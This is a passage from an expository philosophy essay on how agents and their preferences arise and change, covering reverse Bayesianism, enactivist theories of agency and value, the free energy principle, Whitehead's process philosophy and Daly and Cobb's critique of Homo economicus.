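Karni and Vierø's rule is that the old states keep their relative probabilities. For any two states s and s′ that the agent already thought possible,

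P_new(s) / P_new(s′) = P_old(s) / P_old(s′)

If an old state has split, its new probability is the total for its parts.

Suppose Columbus starts with a probability of 0.5 that he will reach India, 0.3 that he will turn back and 0.2 that he will sink. Then he realizes he might find unknown land. If he gives this a probability of 0.2, the others shrink to 0.4, 0.24 and 0.16. If he gives it 0.6, they shrink to 0.2, 0.12 and 0.08. Reaching India is two and a half times as likely as sinking in every case, so both revisions obey the rule. The rule doesn't determine how probable the new possibility is or, when an act is new, how to divide an old state's probability between its parts.

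Karni and Vierø answer that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't explain where an agent's first probabilities come from either. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, add an assumption that narrows down the new probabilities. Karni and Vierø (2016) also model agents who expect to discover something they can't yet describe, and who assign it a utility in advance.

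To derive the rule, Karni and Vierø assume that the discovery doesn't change how the agent ranks lotteries over the old consequences. Columbus can learn of a new continent, but the values he places on reaching India, turning back and sinking must stay the same. A transformative experience may violate this assumption.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, deny that rationality always requires keeping the old ratios. They imagine someone who knows that tonight's film at her local cinema is a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. She considers German twice as likely as French. Then she realises that the film could be a drama. If being a drama has no bearing on the film's language, she should still consider German twice as likely.

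But suppose she also knows that this cinema gets all its dramas from France, and gives "drama" a probability of 1/4. The thrillers and comedies share the other 3/4 in the old ratio, so German gets 1/2 and French gets 1/4. The dramas add another 1/4 to French, so the two languages are now equally likely. This is consistent with Karni and Vierø's theorem, which is about complete states such as "German comedy" and "French comedy", and those keep their ratio. But she has to know how a new possibility is connected to the old ones before she can tell which ratios to keep. Steele and Stefánsson think that becoming aware of something replaces the whole set of possibilities, leaving no clear line between the beliefs it affects and those it doesn't.

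In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) therefore separates two steps. The agent first revises its set of possibilities, then extends its beliefs to the new set. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow for discoveries that rule out something the agent used to think possible. Schipper (2025) lets an agent that is slightly unsure of its old probabilities drop them altogether when it becomes aware of something new, and suggests that this may suit transformative experiences better.

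All these models describe what an agent should believe after a discovery, but they don't explain how people come up with new options. Lane, Malerba, Maxfield and colleagues (1996), in *Choice and action*, argue that relationships between people can generate actions that can't be attributed to any one of them, and that innovation depends on this. For instance, an engineer and a customer might come up with a product while talking that neither had in mind before. Perkins (2011), in *Practical Reason Unbound*, concludes that we should keep rational choice theory but expect it to explain decisions well only where people face a stable set of possibilities.

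### Who has changed?

When we say that someone's preferences have changed, we assume that the same person had the old ones and has the new ones. Davis argues in *Identity, Capabilities, and Changing Economics* that mainstream economics can't explain who this person is, because it came to treat an individual's utility function as her identity. On that view, a person can't survive a change in her utility function, so a woman who disliked opera can't be the same woman who later enjoys it.

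Davis also finds this conception of the individual circular. We pick out the individual by her preferences and then say that the preferences are hers. The problem is worse in Stigler and Becker's theory, where everyone has the same tastes, so a utility function can't distinguish any two people.

An economist could reply that a utility function, like a person's height, describes her but doesn't make her who she is. We can recognise the opera lover by her body, her memories and the life she has led. This reply answers the objection, but it relies on an account of the person that the model doesn't contain. Davis would base such an account on people's place in a society and its history. He criticises recent approaches that count the ability to adjust as part of what people are but still treat them as made up only of preferences. In his view, these approaches can't explain how people choose and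 act freely.

If a person is identified by her weighing relation, Dietrich and List's model allows her to survive more changes. She remains the same person when she stops caring about sweetness and starts caring about health, but not if she starts to weigh them differently. Pettigrew's proposal needs an independent account of the person even more. Rosa can't pick out her past and future selves by looking for shared preferences, because she is weighing their views where they differ from hers.

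## The enactivist account of how agents and their values arise

The standard model starts with an agent that already has preferences, whereas enactivists ask how a part of the world becomes a distinct agent for which things can go well or badly. They argue that living systems, through their activity, create their own identity and with it what matters to them. The biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch set out this approach in 1991 in *The Embodied Mind*.

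### How a bacterium makes itself

A bacterium breaks down sugar and uses the energy to build new molecules. Some of these are enzymes, which speed up the reactions that build molecules. Others go into the membrane, which stops the enzymes from drifting away. These reactions build the membrane and would stop without it.

Enactivists call this arrangement operational closure. Every process in the network depends on at least one other process in it and helps keep at least one other going. The network still needs things from outside, such as the sugar the bacterium finds, which isn't part of the network because the bacterium doesn't produce it.

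The network is also precarious, which means each process would run down without the others. Enzymes fall apart and membranes leak, so the bacterium has to keep replacing them. The parts of a car engine also depend on one another while it runs, but they remain in place when someone switches it off.

Enactivists call a network autonomous if it is both operationally closed and precarious. A self-driving car isn't autonomous in this sense, however well it drives, because it can't rebuild itself.

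According to enactivists, a bacterium's autonomy determines its boundary, so an observer doesn't have to choose where the agent ends. Enzymes and the membrane belong to the bacterium because they depend on its network and contribute to it. This criterion leaves some cases unclear. For example, the layer of warm air in an animal's fur helps keep the animal alive and exists only because of the animal's heat, so it might count as part of the animal. The observer also has to choose a level of description, such as chemical reactions or whole organs, before looking for closure.

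Because the network can fail, events can be good or bad for it. Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher (2007), in *Horizons for the Enactive Mind*, define value as how far a situation affects the viability of a precarious, self-sustaining process that creates an identity. Sugar is good for the bacterium because the bacterium is such a process and sugar helps sustain it, but sugar has no value for a stone.

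Sense-making requires a system to be adaptive as well as to sustain itself. An adaptive system registers that it is heading towards failure and acts to change course. A candle flame sustains itself, since its heat melts and vaporises the wax it burns, but it does nothing to protect itself when the wind rises. Some bacteria adapt by changing their internal chemistry, and others by swimming. A swimming bacterium compares the amount of sugar around it now with the amount a few seconds ago. If the amount is rising, it swims for longer before it tumbles and sets off in a random direction, so on average it moves towards the sugar.

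Enactivists use the term "sense-making" for evaluating and regulating encounters in this way, by what they mean for the organism's continuation. Sense-making can go wrong. Di Paolo and his co-authors imagine a bacterium that swims towards saccharin because it treats the sweetener as a sign of food. The bacterium can't use saccharin as food, and the consequences for its metabolism make this a mistake.

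Real bacteria are a problem for this account. The biologist Julius Adler showed in 1969 that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can't metabolise and ignores some that it can. Its receptors detect the chemicals, not their effect on its metabolism. Evolution explains this easily, because ancestors with those receptors found more food. Enactivists can answer that some other bacteria respond to their energy levels, and that evolution explains how the receptors arose but not why food is good for the bacterium now. But then sugar's value to the bacterium and the mechanism that makes the bacterium pursue it have different explanations, and the enactivist account explains the value better than the mechanism.

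One can also ask why the bacterium's survival should count as a norm rather than just something that happens. To answer this, Di Paolo and his co-authors rely on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued that we know from our own case what it is for a living thing to be concerned with its own existence. They accept that no argument will convince a reader who can't find this concern in their own experience.

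### Three conditions for agency

In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde turned these ideas into a definition of agency with three conditions:

- Individuality: the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings through its own activity.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is an active source of its interaction with the environment, and can change how the two affect each other.
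- Normativity: the system regulates this interaction by norms of its own, so what it does can succeed or fail.

The swimming bacterium meets all three conditions. A bacterium that responds to trouble only by changing its internal chemistry meets the first but not the second. A tremor in someone's hand comes from her body, but she isn't regulating it by any norm, so it isn't an action. A thermostat fails the first condition because a manufacturer made it and set its boundaries, and the third because the target temperature matters to the people in the room, not to the thermostat.

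This definition picks out systems for which the effects of their actions matter. The test in *Discovering Agents* picks out systems that pursue effects, meaning those that would change their policy if their actions had different effects, so the two classify some systems differently. A single bacterium makes and maintains itself, but it might go on following an inherited swimming rule even if the rule led it away from food. It would then fail the test unless the modeller included the evolution of its species. A program that learns to play chess passes the test but doesn't make or maintain itself.

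### Can one part of an agent do the valuing?

Some theories of the brain include a value system, a group of neurons that evolved to respond to good results. For instance, when a hand comes close to the object it is reaching for, the value system becomes active and strengthens the connections that produced the movement. Actor-critic learning programs are similarly divided into a part that selects actions and a part that evaluates them.

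Di Paolo and colleagues think no separate part of an agent can determine what is good or bad for it. They give the example of a patient who takes increasing doses of a drug until his metabolism depends on it. A dose that would once have killed him now keeps him alive. The drug's value to him has reversed because his whole body has changed, and no module that evolved to judge drugs caused the reversal.

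Their main evidence is a pair of simulations with a two-wheeled robot that has a light sensor on each side. In the first, an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and varies the best-performing designs over many generations, produced a small neural network to steer the robot towards lights and output a signal that rose as the robot got closer.

The signal tracked the robot's progress well by going up when the left sensor was on and down when the right sensor was on. The robot approached each light so that its left sensor stayed on while its right sensor went on and off, for shorter and shorter periods. Once it arrived, it circled the light with only the left sensor on. "Left on, right off" therefore meant "close to the light", but only for a robot that moved this way.

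In the second simulation, the connections that steered the robot could change to maximise the signal. The robot's behaviour soon got worse. As its movements changed, "left on, right off" no longer meant that the light was close, but the connections kept changing to raise the signal. The robot ended up avoiding the light in a wide circle, which kept the left sensor on and the right one off. Di Paolo and his co-authors call this semantic drift.

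The simulations show that a signal can track success well and still be a bad guide for learning. This doesn't mean that every value module must fail, because the signal evolved in a robot that wasn't learning from it, so evolution couldn't make it reliable under learning. Di Paolo and his co-authors accept that such modules have worked in robots with fixed wiring and a narrow range of behaviour. They ask how a living body, whose material is always changing, could keep a module's signal stable. A defender of value systems could answer that evolution has had a long time to solve this problem.

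Another of their robots had no value module, so no single part of it rated lights as good. Each of its artificial neurons adjusted its connections to keep its own activity within a certain range, and an evolutionary algorithm selected networks that both stayed in this range and approached lights. When the experimenters swapped the left and right sensors, the robot at first moved away from the light. This disturbed its internal activity, its connections changed, and it eventually approached lights again, although no robot in its evolutionary history had had its sensors swapped. The experimenters still partly determined the robot's values, because they had chosen lights as the target and made stable activity depend on reaching them.

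Di Paolo and his co-authors also argue against inherited values by imagining a mutation that makes an organism treat poison as good. If genes fixed an organism's values, they say, poison would really have a positive value for the mutant even while the poison was killing it. This seems absurd to them, because poison could be good only for an organism that thrived on it.

A decision theorist can reply that the mutant *prefers* poison even though it is bad for it, much as smokers prefer to smoke. The enactivist concept of value is closer to an organism's needs than to its ranking of options. It may explain why anything is good for an organism, but it doesn't replace an account of what the organism will choose. Di Paolo and his co-authors partly accept this. They say addiction may have a metabolic explanation, but smoking isn't about survival in the way breathing is. They think people have several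 sources of value that can conflict, and that how these form a single self is an open question.

### Making sense of a choice

The argument about value modules applies to bacteria as much as to people, but another enactivist criticism concerns only decisions that people are at least partly aware of. In *Embodied, Enacted and Experienced Decision-Making*, Strle argues that decision research takes options and outcomes as given, although a situation has neither until a person makes sense of it.

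In a well-known experiment, people start with a loan of 2,000 dollars and draw a hundred cards from four decks, without knowing which decks lose money. The experimenters have decided in advance what the options are, what counts as an outcome and that drawing a card is a decision. Strle sees some value in such studies, but he objects that they reveal little about how the participants understood the task, and that researchers then apply the results to everyday decisions with far more serious consequences.

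He cites interviews in which experienced fire commanders said that at a fire they had thought of one workable course of action and followed it, without comparing alternatives. If a researcher had given them a written list of options and asked for the best, they would have picked one, and the researcher could have concluded that they choose among alternatives at real fires too.

Strle draws evidence from Michael van Manen's study of parents with babies in intensive care. Doctors asked one couple whether to keep their son, who might survive with severe disabilities, on life support. The parents never saw this as a choice. They wanted to give him a chance, and if he died, they did not want to have taken his death away from him. Another couple had to decide about a drug that would keep their daughter alive but might damage her brain. They thought through many possibilities, felt overwhelmed,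 and let the decision depend on a brain examination. A mother choosing between palliative care and a heart transplant for her daughter kept returning to the question after she had decided, until at some point she stopped hearing the risks and knew what she had to do.

A doctor could describe each of these situations by briefly listing the treatments and their probable results. For the first couple, that list would leave out the difference between letting their son die and taking his death away from him. Under Arrow's rule that outcomes include everything that matters to the agent, a modeller would have to add this difference, and would probably learn of it only by talking to the parents. Strle's argument therefore supports a change in method, in which researchers systematically ask people how they experienced a decision.

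It gives less reason to abandon the model. A ranking may still represent what the parents did once their view of the situation is clear. Strle's claim is modest, since he accepts that people who share a culture and an environment won't understand their situations in arbitrarily different ways. He also says that a fully unconscious process isn't decision-making, so in his sense of the term a bacterium makes no decisions, even though enactivists would say it makes sense of its world.

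### Finding someone in the dark

Enactivists also say that sense-making can take place between people. The best-known evidence is an experiment on "perceptual crossing" that Malika Auvray, Charles Lenay and John Stewart published in 2009.

Two blindfolded people in separate places each moved a cursor left and right along a line whose ends joined up. Whenever a cursor touched something, its owner felt a tap on the finger. Each person could meet three things, all the same size:

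- the other person's cursor
- a lure that followed the other person's cursor at a fixed distance
- an object that didn't move

Each tap felt the same whatever the cursor had touched. The lure also moved exactly as the other person did, so participants couldn't identify it by its movements. The participants had to click whenever they thought they had met the other person.

| | Share of clicks | Share of contacts |
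|---|---|---|
| Other person's cursor | 66% | 52% |
| Moving lure | 23% | 15% |
| Fixed object | 11% | 33% |

Two thirds of the clicks were correct. But people were no more likely to click after touching the other person than after touching the lure. The ratio of clicks to contacts was about 1.3 for the other person and 1.5 for the lure. People clicked on the other person more often because they touched the other person more often.

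This happened because people who felt something tended to turn back and cross it again. If Anna touches Ben's lure, she turns back, but Ben feels nothing and moves on, taking the lure with him. If Anna touches Ben's cursor, Ben feels her too, so both turn back and keep meeting. Only these mutual encounters are stable, so the two people find each other although neither can tell the other from the lure. Enactivists therefore attribute the result to the pair rather than to either person.

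The fixed object, by contrast, caused a third of the contacts but only a ninth of the clicks, so each person could tell on their own that it wasn't the partner.

Di Paolo and colleagues put simulated agents in the same environment and found that even this distinction depended on the interaction. An agent scanning a fixed object passes over it at its own speed. Two agents crossing in opposite directions pass each other faster, so the contact is shorter and the partner seems smaller. The agents stayed with things that seemed small. Changing the size of the fixed object could fool them, which suggests that people use some other method.

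The experiment shows that studying one person at a time can miss how a task gets done. Unlike players who use team reasoning, Anna and Ben don't work out what the two of them should do. But the result doesn't make the pair an agent by the 2009 definition, since nothing suggests that it maintains itself or has norms of its own. The experimenters also gave both people the goal of finding each other, so the experiment is about how people recognise something, not how they come to value it.

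### A habit that keeps itself going

A simulation published in 2014 by Matthew Egbert and Xabier Barandiaran comes closer to showing how a norm could arise. They wanted to model habits as patterns of behaviour that sustain themselves, much as the reactions in a bacterium do.

At any moment, their simulated robot has certain sensor readings and certain motor settings. Its controller stores a record of the combinations it passes through. Each record contains the combination, the way it was changing at the time, and a weight. The controller then works as follows:

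1. When the robot comes close to a combination it has been in before, the controller changes the motors in the way they changed then.
2. It also steers the robot back towards the recorded combination if the robot has drifted slightly away.
3. Records with more weight have more influence.
4. A record gains weight while the robot is near its combination, and all records lose weight steadily.

Suppose a record loses 1 unit of weight per minute and gains 10 per minute while the robot is exactly at the record's combination. The robot must then spend at least a tenth of its time there, or the record will fade. A pattern of movement can last only if it brings the robot back to the same combinations often enough.

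Under some conditions, the robot settled into patterns of movement that sustained themselves. It might move back and forth near a light, for example, because that movement produced the sensor readings that caused it to repeat the movement. The program contains no instruction to stay near the light and does not score the result. The pattern also depends on the surroundings. If someone removed the light, the readings would change, the robot would stop revisiting the old combinations of readings and movements, and the habit would die out.

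One can still write a utility function for the robot, as for any policy, but one would have to derive it from the robot's habit and change it whenever the robot formed a new habit. The simulation's own rule is shorter and also predicts how habits form and disappear.

It is less clear that the habit has a norm, because Egbert and Barandiaran programmed the records to fade, whereas a bacterium's enzymes break down on their own. Even if a habit does have a norm, it may not be the person's norm. A smoking habit keeps itself going while it harms the smoker, so what is good for the habit may be bad for the person.

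### Reward from the body

Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin (2014) offer a way to get values from an organism's bodily needs while keeping the mathematics of reward. They describe the body's internal state H by a list of quantities, such as temperature, water and glucose. Each quantity hᵢ has a set point hᵢ*, its ideal level. The drive D measures how far the body is from all its set points together:

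D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The numbers n and m determine how strongly large gaps count. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(H before) − D(H after)

If n and m are both 2, the drive is the ordinary straight-line distance. Suppose an animal is 3 units short of water and has all the glucose it needs. Its drive is 3, and drinking 3 units brings the drive to 0, so the reward is 3. If the animal then drinks another 3 units, the drive goes back up to 3 and the reward is −3. The same drink is rewarding or punishing depending on the state of the body. If the animal instead starts 3 units short of water and 4 units short of glucose, its drive is √(9 + 16) = 5. Drinking 3 units reduces the drive only to 4, so the reward is 1, which is less than the same drink gives an animal that has enough glucose.

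Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises such rewards also keeps its body as close as possible to the set points, provided that later rewards count for less. If the animal multiplies each reward by γ for every step of delay, where γ is between 0 and 1, the rewards add up to

D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

Here D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives after each step. The animal can't change D₀, so it gets the most reward by keeping the later drives small. If γ were 1, the rewards would add up to the first drive minus the last, and the animal would have no reason to hurry.

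In their model, the animal can also learn from the taste of food, which it uses as an estimate of what the food will do for its body. This explains why an animal may keep eating saccharine. It also allows a precise description of the imagined bacterium's mistake, as an estimate that predicts a smaller drive when the drive stays the same.

This is a good reply to the charge that reward must come from outside the organism. Water is rewarding because of the state of the body, and the model still gives a complete and transitive ranking of bodily states, from the smallest drive to the largest. But the set points are inputs to the model. In the patient who came to depend on his drug, the ideal level of the drug had changed, and the formula doesn't describe how. Also, in a computer simulation, a growing drive has no effect on the system unless a programmer has written one in.

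### Preferred states as expected states

The neuroscientist Karl Friston goes further with his free energy principle and tries to do without a separate measure of value. A living organism stays within a small range of states. A person's body temperature, for instance, is nearly always close to 37°C. Friston treats the states an organism is usually in as the ones it "expects", and says that it acts to avoid surprise.

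The surprise of an observation here is −ln p, where p is its probability under the organism's model of the world. If a temperature near 37 degrees has a probability of 0.95 and one near 41 has a probability of 0.001, their surprises are about 0.05 and 6.9. Organisms can't calculate surprise directly, but free energy is easier to calculate and is never lower than surprise, so an organism that keeps its free energy low also keeps its surprise low. It can lower its free energy by changing its model to fit what it observes, or by acting so that its observations fit the model, as when a person who feels too hot moves into the shade.

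"Expect" must have a technical meaning here, because people hope for things they think unlikely, and a prisoner may expect a cell without wanting one. A well-known objection is that an organism that wanted to avoid surprise would sit in a dark room. Friston answers that humans expect, in his sense, to eat, move and explore, so a dark room would soon surprise them.

This brings the theory very close to utility. If we use the logarithm of an outcome's probability as its utility, the least surprising outcome has the highest utility. We can also turn any finite list of utilities into expectations. Utilities of 1 and 0, for example, become probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27. Unless something else fixes the expectations, the principle can fit as many kinds of behaviour as a utility function can.

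Several writers have presented the free energy principle as a mathematical version of enactivism. Di Paolo, Thompson and the cognitive scientist Randall Beer rejected this in 2022. Their main objection is that the mathematics assumes the organism reaches a steady state, in which the probability of finding it in each of its possible states no longer changes, whereas organisms keep changing which states are possible for them. When someone learns to drive, for example, her body, skills and surroundings come to affect one another in new ways, which makes new states possible and changes the probabilities.

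Defenders could say that learning to drive is a move from one steady state to another within a life that is steady overall. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer reply that this might explain some switches between routine activities, but not how someone takes up a new activity or gives up an old one. If the defenders assume only short steady periods, they need another theory for what happens between them, which is what interests enactivists most.

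They also object to how the principle draws an organism's boundary. It uses a Markov blanket, a set of variables between inside and outside. Once we know the state of the blanket, learning about the outside gives us no more information about the inside. Defenders have compared this to a cell membrane and to operational closure. But radiation and heat affect the inside of a cell without going through its senses, and the cell may deal with the effects only afterwards, as a body does when it responds to an infection with a fever. The modeller also assumes the blanket, whereas a bacterium makes its own membrane.

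Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer consider the objection about time more serious than the one about boundaries, which a different definition of "internal" and "external" might resolve. They think the objection about time makes the two theories incompatible as they stand. They don't claim that the principle can't be revised to meet their objections, and they accept that its methods can be useful for analysing data.

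The philosopher Nave (2022) argues in *Every body's gotta eat* that the principle misses what is special about living things. A pendulum also returns to its usual state when someone pushes it, so if that were enough for having a goal, pendulums would have goals. A defender of the principle could accept that conclusion, or say that goals are only a convenient way of describing a system, but neither answer suits someone who thinks that organisms really have goals and pendulums don't.

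She mainly compares a bacterium with the control centre of Britain's electricity grid. The centre monitors millions of sensors, forecasts demand and brings in reserve power to keep the voltage steady. It depends on its own success, since it runs on electricity and its backup generators would last only so long in a blackout. But its wires and transistors would survive the blackout, and it could start again when the power came back. A bacterium that runs out of energy falls apart, so she argues that only the bacterium has to act in order to exist.

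Frozen bacteria are a partial exception to this contrast. Laboratories keep them for years, and many start growing again when thawed. While they are frozen, their parts survive without any activity, as the control centre's parts do. Nave could reply that freezing only delays the decay, and that bacteria at ordinary temperatures don't get this delay.

Nave doesn't think that enactivists have won the argument either. She criticises their usual definition of autonomy because it mentions only processes that depend on one another. In the water cycle, evaporation, clouds and rain also depend on one another, yet few people would say that the weather has goals. She prefers a definition in terms of constraints, which are structures that direct a flow of energy or matter without being used up by it. A membrane and an enzyme are constraints. In an organism, the processes that each constraint directs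 help to rebuild the other constraints, so the structure depends on the activity and the activity on the structure. This fits the enactivists' own example of the bacterium, and explains better than their definition does why the control centre isn't like it. (Philosophers who think that organisms are processes and not things draw on the same facts about decay and repair.)

### Planning for what isn't there

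A bacterium responds to sugar that it can detect, while a person in Brighton can plan a trip to La Rochelle, compare two pensions or picture the house she grew up in. The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued in 1994 that such abilities require internal representations, because the things she is thinking about aren't there to interact with. This isn't a problem for a preference ordering, which can include outcomes that are far away or will never happen.

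Di Paolo and colleagues admit that enactivism hasn't explained these abilities, but maintain that it can. They suggest starting with children's play. When a child moves a spoon along the table and makes engine noises, her movements give the spoon a new meaning as a car. She knows that it is still a spoon, which is part of the fun. She then has to respect what she has made up, so the car has to stay on the road. In another of their examples, a child who has bounced a ball nine times is unhappy because she can't manage a tenth. She invented this norm, since nobody needs to bounce a ball ten times, but she now takes it as seriously as a bodily need.

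This is a plausible account of how people come to have goals unrelated to survival, which the standard model doesn't try to explain. It is only the beginning of an account of planning, because it doesn't explain how someone goes from playing with a spoon to comparing pensions. Its authors call it speculative.

In *Enactive Problem Solving and Chatbot Architectures*, Viale and Gallagher (2026) argue that real problem solving is a series of actions with feedback. One of their examples is choosing a university, which the standard model treats as a list of alternatives with probabilities and utilities. People move around to get a better look, talk to others, make drawings and try things out, and new possibilities appear as they do so. They still deliberate, but they do much of it through these activities. What a person can do also depends on her skills, her mood and what her society allows.

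On this account, a student choosing a university would visit a campus, talk to people who study there, and discover a course she hadn't heard of. That describes how options arise better than a finished list does. But she might also use a table with a score for each university, and filling it in would be an expected-utility calculation on paper. Or she might lie awake and imagine living in each city, with no tools and nobody to talk to. Viale and Gallagher show that much planning takes place outside the head, but that leaves open how the rest works.

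Viale and Gallagher apply the idea to therapy chatbots. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, mostly turned what people typed into questions. Some newer systems have an explicit model of beliefs, desires and intentions, and lead the conversation along predetermined paths. Viale and Gallagher suggest that the simpler program may do more good, because it leaves the user freer to work on the problem.

Enactivism also offers a standard for judging whether an AI system has values of its own. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour and whether it sets the criteria itself. They say a program that learns from labelled examples can do neither, because people supply the right answers, and that the same is true of large language models that learn to predict text. A reinforcement learning system is better able to evaluate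 its behaviour, because it learns from the results of its actions whether they were good, but it doesn't set the criteria, because a designer chooses the reward. Many developers now train language models with reinforcement learning too, but this doesn't change where the criteria come from.

Some systems generate part of their own reward, for example by rewarding themselves for getting better at predicting what will happen. Rafiee and Sutton think even these fall short of autonomy in the enactivist sense, in which norms arise from the way a system maintains itself. They leave open what self-maintenance would mean for an artificial agent, and mention maintaining its battery, hardware or learned skills as possibilities. A robot that recharges because its designer rewards a full battery would still be following the designer's norm, even though it needs the charge to keep working.

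## The process-philosophical account

Enactivists say that a living thing keeps itself in existence through its activity. Process philosophers go further and say that a living thing is an activity. On their view, processes are basic, and what we call things are stable patterns within them. If this is right, an agent with a lasting ranking is a pattern that something sustains, and decision theorists start with an agent whose persistence needs explaining.

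### Whirlpools and dogs

A whirlpool in a river may last for years, although the water in it changes every few seconds. We can point to it, count it and recognise it the next day, yet it is only water moving in a certain way, and it disappears if the river stops flowing.

Dupré and Nicholson (2018) argue in *A Manifesto for a Processual Philosophy of Biology* that organisms are processes that persist while their matter is replaced. In the human body, the cells lining the stomach last about five days, the outer skin renews itself every two weeks, and the skeleton renews itself about every ten years. They imagine an alien that identifies objects by listing the matter in them. It visits a living dog and a robot dog, then returns a few years later. It recognises the robot, but concludes that a different dog has taken the living dog's place.

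The traditional view, which goes back to Aristotle, starts with things and treats change as something that happens to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Process Philosophy*, process philosophers accept that the world has stable features but regard this stability as the regular behaviour of interacting processes. They also point out that some processes occur without a separate thing performing them, as when it rains.

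If processes are basic, we have to explain why some of them stay the same, as when a whirlpool keeps its shape for a year, rather than why things change. Stigler and Becker told economists to explain changes in behaviour without assuming that tastes had changed, whereas a process philosopher would ask what keeps tastes the same.

Machines don't raise this question in the same way, because they stay intact when nobody is using them. Nicholson argues elsewhere that organisms also serve their own purposes, whereas a machine serves those of the people who make or use it.

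So far this is close to enactivism, but the two views differ about boundaries. Enactivists say that a bacterium determines its own boundary. For Dupré and Nicholson, the number of individuals in a case can depend on what we want to know. Some aphids, for example, have bacteria in their cells that make nutrients for them and could not live anywhere else, and we can count an aphid and its bacteria as one individual or several. A person and her gut microbes are one system for a doctor who wants to keep her healthy, but many organisms for a biologist tracing their ancestry. Rivers are a simpler case, since only convention makes the Missouri a tributary of the Mississippi, even though the Missouri is longer. If organisms are like this too, a decision theorist can't always rely on biology to settle which system to treat as the agent.

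Dupré and Nicholson take the usefulness of process concepts in biology as a good reason to believe that the living world consists of processes. The reviewer Adam Ferner calls this one of the more controversial features of their project. One can doubt the inference, since engineers may find it useful to model traffic as a fluid even though it consists of individual cars.

### Moments that take up their past

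The best-known process philosopher is Alfred North Whitehead, a mathematician who turned to philosophy and published his main system in 1929. His basic units are events that he called actual occasions. Each occasion takes up earlier ones through links he called prehensions and combines them into something new. It then ends, and later occasions take it up in turn.

No occasion lasts, so a lasting individual has to be a series of occasions, each inheriting a common character from those before it. In one of Whitehead's examples, a man is angry now partly because the present moment continues his anger of a quarter of a second ago. The traveller's preference for Cardiff over Bangkok would work in the same way, rather than as a stored ranking that stays the same while she changes. It lasts as long as each moment of her life inherits it from the one before, and it may change a little each time.

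One can accept that processes are basic without accepting Whitehead's system. Dupré and Nicholson find his main book close to unintelligible in places, and they reject his view that something like experience exists throughout nature. They also think processes are continuous and don't consist of indivisible events.

Another of Whitehead's ideas has had more influence on economics. In *Science and the Modern World*, Whitehead (1925) described the "fallacy of misplaced concreteness", the error of mistaking an abstraction for the concrete thing. People make this error when they apply conclusions drawn from an abstraction to the world without considering what the abstraction leaves out. Whitehead accepted abstractions themselves, since nobody can think without them. His main example of the fallacy was the idea in physics that matter is completely present at a single instant. A musical note shows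 what is wrong with this idea, because it takes time to sound and does not exist at a single instant.

Whitehead also applied the idea to economics. He credited early economists with clearing up many errors but thought their abstractions had dehumanised industry. As *A.N. Whitehead's Fallacy of Misplaced Concreteness* recounts, the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen later called misplaced concreteness the cardinal sin of standard economics.

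### Homo economicus

Herman Daly, an economist who studied under Georgescu-Roegen, and the theologian John Cobb organised much of their 1989 book *For the Common Good* around four such abstractions. The Whitehead Research Project's *Addendum* lists them as the market, economic success, land and Homo economicus, the self-interested individual of economic theory.

Economic success is the easiest of these to check. Governments usually measure it by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces. *Economics for the Common Good* (Cobb 1998) discusses a broader measure of welfare that the economists William Nordhaus and James Tobin calculated for the United States. They added the value of leisure and housework, and subtracted most government spending. From 1929 to 1965 their measure grew about two thirds as fast as GDP, and they concluded from this that GDP was a good enough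 guide, although from 1947 to 1965 their measure grew only one sixth as fast.

Cobb and his colleagues then made their own index, which included environmental damage and the distribution of income. It rose with GDP in the 1950s but fell in the 1980s while GDP continued to rise. Cobb admits that the index is very crude, and anyone who included different things would get different results. Still, these comparisons are a reason to doubt that a measure of production also measures welfare. GDP remains useful for other purposes, such as forecasting tax revenue.

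Homo economicus tries to get as many goods as possible for as little work as possible, and deals with other people only through exchange and contracts. Daly, in *Homo Economicus Versus Person-in-Community*, objects mainly that this makes a person's relations external. A relation is external if the person would be the same without it, as a book is the same whichever book stands next to it. A relation is internal if it is part of what makes the person who they are. Daly describes himself as a son, husband, father, friend and citizen, and thinks there would be little left of him without these relations. He also counts his relation to air as internal, because he has lungs.

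Daly and Cobb therefore propose replacing Homo economicus with the "person-in-community". Economists sometimes treat households instead of individuals as the basic units, but those households have only external relations to one another, according to the Whitehead Research Project's entry.

Daly puts the point too strongly. A man whose wife dies stops being a husband, but he is the one who grieves for her, so he must have survived the loss. Their marriage may have shaped him deeply, but he still exists after it ends. Not every relation can be internal either, because then buying a different newspaper would turn someone into a different person. Daly himself objects when advertisers persuade people that owning a Lexus is part of who they are. He therefore needs a way to tell which relations are internal, but he gives only examples.

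Bennett (2023), in *Contextual Economics*, defends a more moderate version of this account, which she takes from the feminist economist Julie Nelson. Nelson holds that people are both distinct individuals and products of their relationships. She rejects both the "separative" self, who could exist without family, society or nature, and the "soluble" self, who is so absorbed in others that she has no thoughts of her own. Daly (1994), in *From Individualism to Person in Community*, likewise warns against treating a community as if all its members were the same.

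### What concern for others leaves out

An economist can reply that a utility function doesn't have to be selfish. Suppose Maria's utility depends on her own consumption, her son's consumption and the hours they spend together:

U = (her consumption) + ½ × (his consumption) + 2 × (hours together)

She will give up one unit of her own consumption if her son gains more than two. She will also turn down an hour's overtime that pays for one unit if it means losing an hour with him. Cobb objects that economists treat giving to others as just one desire among many, and the second term does treat it that way. But the third term addresses part of Daly's criticism, because it makes her welfare depend on the relationship itself.

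On Daly's view, the formula still treats Maria's son as something she has attitudes towards. If we replace the ½ and the 2 with zeros, it describes the same woman with different tastes. But if being his mother is part of who she is, we can't remove the relationship and leave everything else about her unchanged. The formula represents how much she cares about her son, but it can't represent the fact that raising him helped make her the person whose ranking this is. A second formula could describe Maria as she would have been without a son, but neither formula shows how the two women are related.

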